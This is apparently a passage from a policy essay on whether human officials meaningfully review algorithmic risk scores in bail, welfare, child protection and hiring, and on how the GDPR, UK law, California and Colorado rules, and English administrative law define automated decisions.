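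RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* supports the same conclusion. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. Many of the extra detentions therefore seem not to have improved public safety. Departures often came from judges who penalized criminal history or the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did.

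A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reflects less well on the tool. Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave judges a report from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, in a random half of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They counted a decision as correct if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested, or didn't impose it on someone who wouldn't have.

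Nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved without it, but random assignment partly solves this problem. The cases with the report and the cases without it should contain the same share of people who would misbehave if spared cash bail. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, judges spared 120 such people without the report and 100 with it. Judges with the report must then have imposed cash bail on 20 more of these people, although nobody can identify which 20.

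In the trial, the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the score or a language model would have made decisions less accurate. The trial was small enough to miss a modest effect. Judges also handled cases both with and without reports, so they might have applied what they learned from the reports to the other cases, which would shrink the measured difference.

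The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool did better than most judges, Angelova and her co-authors let the tool rank defendants and then released as many as the judge had. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and Imai took the recommendations as they stood, including the threshold at which the tool recommended cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still have its threshold in the wrong place, in which case a court could keep the score and change the recommendation attached to it.

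*Man and machine* reviews the research on courts as a whole and concludes that automated aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Poland's job centres

Polish clerks treated a nominally advisory result very differently. According to GISWatch, job centres used profiling from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. A clerk interviewed the jobseeker, software gave each entry between 0 and 8 points, and the total put the person in one of three profiles. People in the third profile had the least access to help, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

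The clerk could change the profile, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the software recorded each change and the clerk was supposed to type in a justification. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, obtained figures showing that clerks changed 0.58% of results. Clerks had little time and feared what supervisors would say, and some trusted the computer to be more objective than they were.

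A rate that low is hard to explain as clerks agreeing with profiles that were nearly always right, because many of their employers did not value the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change.

The override rate does not count cases in which a clerk influenced the profile before the software calculated it. The clerk asked the questions and entered the answers, so a clerk who wanted a particular profile could try to obtain it that way. Officials working with the American disability grid had the same kind of power over their findings. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes that how automated the system was depended above all on what its users did. Nobody compared profiled jobseekers with similar jobseekers whom clerks had assessed without the software,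 so the number of decisions that profiling changed is unknown.

### Calls about children at risk

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a survey which found that 26 American states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021. The best-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, the tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that the child will later be removed from home. A call screener then decides whether the agency should investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

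For a time, a technical fault caused some inputs to be miscalculated, including those on families' earlier contact with the agency, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

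The screeners could resist the fault without noticing it because, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in its summary of the study, they had access to the correct information in the agency's data systems. A screener who reads about three earlier investigations will probably take a call seriously whatever the score is. The screeners' resistance is good evidence that they were still making their own assessments, which people with automation bias stop doing. It is weaker evidence that they could catch other errors. If the tool had given too much weight to correct information, nothing in the records would have exposed the mistake. The fault also wasn't random, and may have mostly affected families with long histories, about whom screeners had more to read.

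Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions in the same office and interviewed the screeners. If the agency had acted on the tool's scores alone, the gap between its investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%, compared with 9% when screeners decided. Screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for things the tool handled badly. After publication, the county supplied updated data, and the main finding held when the researchers reran their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

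The 20% figure describes a policy the county never had, and depends on which scores would trigger an investigation. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were better, because an agency often doesn't learn what happened to a child after it closed the case.

In Allegheny, screeners made the tool's results less unequal. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another agency, found that a tool did the same for workers' decisions. It compared decisions made with access to a risk score to decisions made without it. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. The paper suggests that workers may have started comparing low-scoring Black children with other low-risk children instead of relying on stereotypes. These workers were keen to treat families fairly, and the paper does not assume that others would respond as they did.

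### Why officials respond so differently

Extra information explains some of the difference. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the family's records. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city had little with which to correct the tool. They decided from a printed report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. But a few judges improved on the tool using much the same report, while Polish clerks almost never corrected theirs, even though they had just interviewed the jobseeker. To improve on a tool, officials must also be able to tell which facts matter and be willing to act on them.

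Officials' willingness to overrule a recommendation depends partly on who takes the blame. Polish clerks who changed a profile left a record with their name on it, but they could blame the computer for a bad profile they had accepted. Kentucky's judges faced no penalty for ignoring scores, and they ignored many. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so greater scrutiny seems to have made judges more cautious without making them more accurate.

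A recommendation can also protect officials who want to be lenient. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover in case the offender reoffended. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) likewise found from interviews in four large criminal courts that judges used scores strategically to manage competing pressures.

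Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released defendants in 54% of the cases where the tool had recommended detention, even though such releases are the decisions most likely to end up in the newspapers. The law there directs judges to release most defendants, and a strong professional norm may outweigh the fear of bad publicity.

Officials' use of recommendations can also decline over time. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits over about four years, and Virginia's also appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges may have found the scores unhelpful, or noticed that nothing happened when they ignored them. Federal judges also gradually moved away from the sentencing guidelines once these became advisory. An evaluation that ended after Kentucky's first six months would have shown a large effect but not its later decline.

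### Generative AI in public offices

Field studies of generative AI in government have mostly measured time saved. In June 2025, the UK's Government Digital Service reported on a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure doesn't measure how often they corrected a draft, or how often they should have. The Department for Business and Trade asked its own Copilot users about errors, and about a fifth of respondents said they had found made-up information in its output. Without an independent check of the documents, nobody can tell how many errors the rest overlooked.

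No judge saw the hypothetical bail decisions that the language model made in the Dane County analysis, so they don't show whether judges would follow or overrule such a model. The model also dates from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Officials' use of drafts is harder to study than their use of scores. Researchers can compare people on either side of a risk score's cut-off, but a draft letter refusing housing support has no cut-off, and an officer who rewrites two of its sentences has neither accepted nor overridden it. Randomly giving some officers the assistant and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues would avoid this problem, much as the child-protection experiment did. Language models may, however, help researchers with the older problem of accounting for what the official knew. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a new randomised trial of the Public Safety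 Assessment in Utah, where the researchers could observe all the information available to judges. They used generative AI to extract the relevant information from police affidavits, which earlier studies of judges' decisions had generally had to leave out.

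## When does the law treat a decision as automated?

Judges in Virginia often departed from recommendations, while Polish clerks almost never did, although both had the power to. Laws on automated decisions have to set a cutoff somewhere between such cases, and lawmakers have chosen very different ones.

Suppose a hiring manager uses software that scores every applicant out of 100. In one case, she reads a candidate's work samples, interviews him, looks at his score of 58 and rejects him. In another, she offers the job to the top-ranked applicant without looking at anything else, thereby rejecting the same candidate and everyone else.

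| Law | The law applies if… | She interviews, then rejects | She takes the top name |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | no person has a real part in the decision, or someone draws strongly on an automated score | Probably not covered | Covered |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | there is no meaningful human involvement | Probably not covered | Covered |
| California: privacy rules | software substantially replaces human decision-making | Not covered, if she understands the score and has authority to decide | Covered |
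| Colorado: SB 26-189 | the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this | Covered |

An employer can be covered by one of these laws without breaking it. The EU prohibits automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies, while the UK allows most of them with safeguards. California and Colorado mainly give candidates information and, in some cases, a way to reach a human reviewer.

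### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

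Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a person at the end of the process. European regulators partly closed this gap in 2018 with guidance that a "token gesture" of oversight doesn't count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023) argue in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that the guidance still assumes too readily that only the final decision matters. If software ranks 200 applicants and a manager considers only the top ten, the ranking has already settled the outcome for the other 190.

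They argued that a ranking or score can itself be a "decision". The GDPR's preamble says that a decision may include a "measure", and its examples include online recruiting without human intervention. They also thought it would be absurd if involving a person who made no practical difference could remove the protection. They acknowledged the objection that if every score that feeds into a human decision counts as a decision, the word "solely" seems to have no effect.

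The EU's Court of Justice largely resolved this question on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. "Solely" still has meaning under this reading because it describes how SCHUFA produced the score, whatever the bank's staff did afterwards. The Court was concerned that applicants would otherwise have nobody to turn to, since the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, denied making a decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that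 applies even if nobody invokes it, which Davis and Schwemer had described as unsettled.

It remains unclear how strongly a recipient must rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. A high refusal rate alone doesn't prove that the score influenced the bank, which might have refused the same people without it. The inference that a score influenced the decision is more convincing when a lender knows little else about the applicant than when an employer has interviewed him.

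The decision by the manager who interviews the candidate is therefore probably outside Article 22, because she has used material of her own. But if the employer's records showed that nobody with a score below 60 ever got a job, however well they interviewed, the candidate could argue that the employer draws strongly on the score. The decision by the manager who takes the top name falls under Article 22, because her part in it is only a token gesture. The software vendor might also be making an automated decision if it produces the scores itself, as SCHUFA did. Asking candidates for consent is unlikely to solve the employer's problem, since European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse a prospective employer.

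Later rulings have dealt with what the person can learn and how an organisation can stay outside the rule. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. Later that year, the Austrian court that cleared the public employment service's jobseeker score relied on the guidelines and controls meant to keep advisers independent of it.

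An organisation that claims human involvement may have to prove it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's removal of drivers from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not adequately explained how qualified the staff were.

A later case against Uber involved decisions with no human review. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority imposed the fine after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Even a temporary suspension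 cost drivers income. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, so no court has yet given a final ruling. Because the authority found these decisions fully automated, the case gives little guidance on how much human involvement is enough.

A decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR may still involve software covered by the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of that Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

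### The United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision therefore counts as automated if no person can really affect it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work.

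The UK's data protection regulator had set out a similar test in its guidance on the old rule. Reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, consider all the available data, and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The interviewing manager would probably pass this test because, although the score counts as profiling, she has also talked to the candidate and seen his work. The manager who takes the top name would not pass.

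The two countries' laws differ more in the legal consequences. A British employer can generally make the second kind of decision lawfully unless it relies on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity, in which case Article 22B keeps restrictions much like the old ones. Under Article 22C, the employer must tell the candidate about the decision and let him respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Critics can fairly object that this puts the burden on the candidate, who has to know his rights and use them after he has lost the job. But an employer that may lawfully let software decide also has less reason to have someone sign off on an automated decision to make it look like a human one.

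Ministers could still change how British law draws the line, because Article 22D lets them specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. British courts may also take the SCHUFA judgment into account, although it doesn't bind them because it came after the UK left the EU. It is unclear whether they would accept that a score can itself be a decision under the new wording.

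### A "determinative" score in Wisconsin

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 22. An influential American test came from *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin criminal case. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the vendor kept the tool's method secret.

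Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges about the scores' limitations, including that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals.

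The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score. That is weak evidence that the score had no effect, since people are bad at telling what influenced them. Seeing "high risk" may make a judge find the other facts more alarming, and he can then cite those facts as independent reasons. The requirement to give other reasons rules out sentences that rest only on the score, but it can't show whether the score changed a particular sentence.

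*Loomis* doesn't govern hiring, but the manager would pass its test in the first version because she can point to the interview and work samples. She would fail it in the second because she has no independent reason to give.

### California's two thresholds

California's new privacy rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes their threshold as relatively high. The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, which happens when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

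- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The manager who takes the top name fails the second requirement. The manager who interviews seems to meet all three, but she could fail the first if nobody has told her what a score of 58 means. That would be strange if she had ignored the score because she didn't understand it. Conversely, a manager could understand the software, read every file and have full authority, yet let the score change her mind in most cases where she would have decided differently. That would count as human involvement under the rules, which cover what the reviewer knows, does and may decide, but not how much the output influences her.

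If the rules apply, the employer must tell candidates in advance that it will use the technology and how it will use it, and explain the technology's role in the decision if they ask. For significant decisions, a business must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Hiring is exempt from this second requirement if the technology is used only to assess whether someone can do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected candidate may therefore learn that software chose someone else but have no right to have a person reconsider. The rules don't apply to businesses that fall below all the thresholds in California's privacy law, one of which is annual revenue of about $28 million.

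California's employment discrimination rules set a much lower threshold. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the October 2025 regulations cover any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. They apply to both versions of the hiring story. The lower threshold makes sense because a biased score can disadvantage a candidate even when a conscientious manager treats it as one factor among several.

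### Discipline and dismissal

A third California law covers people who already have a job. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, the person's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or judges to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

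Suppose the hiring manager now runs a warehouse, where software flags an employee as unproductive. She breaks the law if she dismisses him because of the flag alone. If she talks to his supervisor and discovers that his scanner was broken, she can't use the flag. If his records support the flag, she can dismiss him, but he must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. If other evidence mattered more to her than the flag, the corroboration requirement doesn't apply. Employers therefore have a reason to say they didn't rely primarily on software.

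Corroboration also differs from an independent assessment because the reviewer begins with the software's conclusion and looks for evidence to support it, which invites automation bias. Much of that evidence may come from the same monitoring. Someone who confirms a low productivity score by checking the idle time that produced it learns nothing new. Witness interviews are better protection, but SB 947 doesn't let workers sue over a superficial review. Only public officials can enforce the law, and penalties are at most $500 per violation.

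SmarterArticles uses Amazon as an example of the problem. Amazon's lawyer wrote in 2018 that the company's system generated productivity warnings and dismissals at a Baltimore warehouse "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, but that doesn't show how often they did.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has the lowest threshold of the four hiring laws in the table. Its SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that never took effect. The new law covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits if an automated output "materially influences" them. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome.

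In August 2026 the department proposed two versions of a rule on what counts as trivial. Under Standard 1, an output was trivial only if its impact was trifling or incidental, and one way to prove independence was to record a judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, an output could be trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) thought businesses would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy, and the department chose that version for its October draft.

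The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. The recruiter Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text, under which there is a presumption of material influence if the software produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. That evidence can show that she:

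- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out her own review;
- had the necessary expertise.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps. In August, neither list included time. Adding it makes the rule more realistic, because an agency that gives its officers four minutes per file would struggle to provide that evidence.

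The rules contain an example almost identical to the hiring one. A manager who looks at work samples and interviews each candidate is still presumed to have been influenced by their scores if she saw them while deciding. Her employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of her review, but it can't if she hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

The August draft also required the decision to be consistent with the output before the presumption arose. Staney's account of the adopted text mentions no such condition, and instead treats a decision against the output as evidence for the employer. If that account is right, a manager who rejects the highest-scoring candidate is also initially presumed to have been influenced by the output, although her employer should find that easy to rebut.

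Within 30 days, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation that includes the software's role. The candidate can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, though not the score itself, and can request a human review where one is commercially reasonable. The employer must confirm that request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and the reviewer must not use AI. August's draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. Employers may have more room to refuse a review for an ordinary job application. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirms that the adopted rules specify when companies can decline.

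None of this is enforceable yet. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not final. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving businesses 60 days to fix a violation. A federal court order also blocks enforcement. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had challenged the 2024 law, and in April 2026 the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of that law and any replacement. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the order, which gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction and bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state can't later penalize violations from before that date. For a time, then,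 Colorado employers will very probably have duties that nobody can enforce.

### Should the threshold be high or low?

Businesses object that a low threshold captures ordinary software. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the draft presumption applies to most software that screens or ranks job applications. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults their output.

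That would make formal authority enough, so both offices in the housing example would qualify, as would the Polish job centres. CCIA's concern about cost is more persuasive. An employer that rejects 10,000 applicants a year may have to give 10,000 individual explanations, many for decisions in which the score made no difference.

Colorado has tried to limit the problem by exempting some tools. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* lists calculators, databases and spreadsheets that require human analysis among the exemptions, along with tools used "solely to summarize". The exemption for summaries is harder to defend than the one for calculators, because a language model that condenses an interview into five lines may leave out the candidate's best answer. The software would then have shaped the manager's decision without giving her a score.

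The strongest business argument is that a presumption based on agreement with the software confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw (2026) made this argument for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so it would be wrong more often with a better tool. Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little, as the example of the veteran benefits officer showed.

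Crenshaw also argued that the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review decisions. This is less convincing, because an employer can rebut the presumption only if a person genuinely reviewed the decision. The employer must also be able to document that review, which may create a lot of paperwork. The Chamber also wanted to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that they exercise no discretion. But Trelleborg's benefits software exercised no discretion either, and it approved or rejected applications with no person involved. Fixed rules are easier to inspect and contest than learned models, which is a good reason to explain them to applicants but doesn't justify exempting the tools that use them.

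Supporters of a low threshold worry that if a law applies only when nobody is involved, the easiest way to avoid it is to have someone click "confirm". In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp the results of an otherwise automated process. California's three requirements are stricter, but a business can meet much of the test on paper with a training course and a job description. EPIC, an American privacy group, thought even Colorado's draft rules would let businesses "continue to avoid responsibility".

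With a low threshold, employers will sometimes explain a score that had no effect, while with a high one, some candidates will lose a job because of a score and never learn that it existed. Colorado's presumption leads to disclosure and possible review, not a finding of discrimination, so a low threshold is easier to justify there than it would be for the EU's prohibition. Banning every decision that a score influenced at all would also stop employers from using scores that make decisions fairer or more accurate.

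The party that has to prove influence is also likely to lose when the evidence is missing. A candidate can't know how long the manager spent on his file or whether she read his work samples, just as subpostmasters couldn't inspect Horizon's error logs. The employer can easily keep these records, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the employer.

Records of a review don't show whether the score changed the decision, and a manager who carries out a full interview may wrongly believe that she made up her own mind. An employer could find out more by hiding the scores from managers in a random selection of interviews.

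## What must a public official still decide in person?

Articles 22A to 22D stop protecting a British claimant once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. But if a council or ministry made the decision, an older body of law still applies, which judges developed to control ministers and their clerks. It governs who uses a power, whether that person keeps an open mind, what they find out before deciding and what reasons they give. Judges can quash a decision that breaks these rules, even if software only gave advice.

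### Who may use the power

When Parliament gives a power to a named person, that person can't normally hand it to somebody else. But ministers couldn't do their jobs if they had to make every decision themselves. During the Second World War, a civil servant requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own, partly because the minister answers for it in Parliament.

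A few powers are so serious that the official who holds them must decide in person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams's 1975 convictions for trying to escape from detention without trial. The detention order was invalid because a junior minister had signed it and the Secretary of State had not considered it himself.

Software fits awkwardly into the *Carltona* principle because it isn't an official whom a minister can instruct or dismiss. In 2017 a tax tribunal cancelled a company's penalty because the law required an officer to assess it and only a computer had done so. Parliament responded in 2020 with a retrospective statute that lets the tax authority use a computer for anything an officer could do. A 1998 statute already let computers make social security decisions if an officer was responsible for operating them. Legislators can therefore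 authorise computers to make decisions quite easily, but neither statute specifies how closely the responsible officer must check the results.

Having the right person sign isn't always enough either. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. A claimant could make the same argument against the one-click office, where officers nearly always confirm the software's denial. It would be harder to prove, because the housing minister had stated his policy openly, while a council probably wouldn't say that its officers follow a score.

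### Keeping an open mind

An official with discretion must not fetter it by applying a fixed rule whatever the circumstances. Under the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), however, an authority with a great many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry in that case could give grants for equipment such as gas cylinders but refused to pay for any item under £25. The House of Lords upheld its refusal to fund a company that had spent more than £4 million on cylinders costing about £20 each.

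A council with discretion over a benefit can use a cut-off score as its policy, but an official must still consider what each claimant says. Suppose a claimant has a high risk score because of missed rent payments, and she explains that a violent partner controlled her bank account. If the software has no input for that fact, her explanation cannot change her score. Only an officer with the time to read her explanation and the power to act on it can take it into account. An officer who confirms the denial without reading it has fettered the discretion, even if the council's written policy allows exceptions.

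The rule has no effect when the law gives the official no discretion. If a statute bars applicants with savings above a certain limit, an officer who refuses all of them is applying the statute.

### What an official must know about the system

*Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1977) concerned a council that had agreed to replace its grammar schools. After an election, the new councillors decided to keep them, which meant selecting pupils within a few months while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) explains that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not, because he never established whether the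 council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

A housing officer's duty to inquire clearly covers the facts about the claimant. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty should also cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that officials should inquire more when they rely on it more.

Even a true accuracy figure may mislead an officer. Suppose a supplier says its software is 90% accurate, meaning that it flags 90% of ineligible claimants and clears 90% of eligible ones. If 50 claimants in 1,000 are ineligible, the software flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 eligible claimants. About two-thirds of the people it flags are therefore entitled to the benefit, but an officer could wrongly take "90% accurate" to mean that a flagged claimant is 90% likely to be ineligible.

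In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, judges held that an authority mainly decides for itself how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because information about a system becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on that system. He may be right in principle, but a council with a supplier's brochure and a short pilot study could probably satisfy a court that defers this much. Craig's approach would make it more likely that someone checks the supplier's claims.

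Equality law already requires more than a human check of each result. South Wales Police used live facial recognition in public places without finding out whether the software made more errors for women or for people from ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer kept its training data secret. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *Bridges* that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality. The police pointed out that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it, but the court didn't accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces. An individual officer can hardly audit a model, so the authority has to investigate it and can then tell its officers what it found.

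### Reasons, and the special case of judges

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and courts require them for many kinds of decision. The reasons given must be the ones the official acted on. A language model can now write a fluent justification for any outcome, including one the official never thought about, so a well-written letter is much weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be.

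Courts have dealt with borrowed reasons before. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a judge had copied about 94% of the words in his judgment from the winning side's written submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly disapproved but let the result stand, because he had added enough to show he had considered the other side's case. Canada's Federal Court was similarly tolerant in *Haghshenas* (2023), where a visa applicant complained about software the immigration department uses to process files. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and it reviewed whether the decision was reasonable, not how the officer had put it together. This approach protects applicants from bad reasons, but it doesn't protect them from a decision backed by plausible reasons that nobody actually held when it was made.

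Unlike a minister, who can act through officials, a judge can't leave a judgment to a clerk, so most proposals for courts describe AI as "merely supporting" the judge. That label covers very different arrangements. Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, distinguishes a system that helps to analyse the case and draft parts of the decision from one that analyses the whole file and drafts a judgment for approval. The judge must approve the result in both cases, but a judge who starts from a finished draft is in much the same position as an officer who opens a file and finds a denial already written.

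Summaries can leave out something important, which is a risk for judges as well as hiring managers. Narrower tools are easier to check. A court in Stuttgart has used one that sorts diesel emissions appeals by features such as engine type, which a judge can verify in seconds. Software helps courts more dependably when it handles whole tasks of this kind than when it takes part in every stage of the judge's reasoning.

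It also matters whether an official decides before consulting AI. In 2023 a Colombian judge asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's right to free treatment and included the answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted this in 2024 because he had already reached and justified his decision, but it also said that AI may not replace a judge. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other errors. Both told the Senate that staff had used AI in drafting the rulings, which were issued before the usual checks. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using AI for legal research or analysis.

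### Statutes that let a computer decide

Some Australian statutes contain deeming provisions that treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that authorise computers to decide. One covers business name registration. Another lets a computer make certain immigration decisions, and a companion provision lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was malfunctioning.

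In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a computer-generated letter from the tax office. Joseph Pintarich owed the office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest for late payment, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a template, and the software generated a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name. The official never read it. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich had asked for the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money, and he paid on time. *'It is a bad look'* reports that in May 2016 the tax office told him it had issued the letter in error and gave him 14 days to pay about A$361,000 in interest.

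All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision to waive the interest required someone to reach a conclusion on the request and then express it. The official had not reached one, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority, so there had been no decision.
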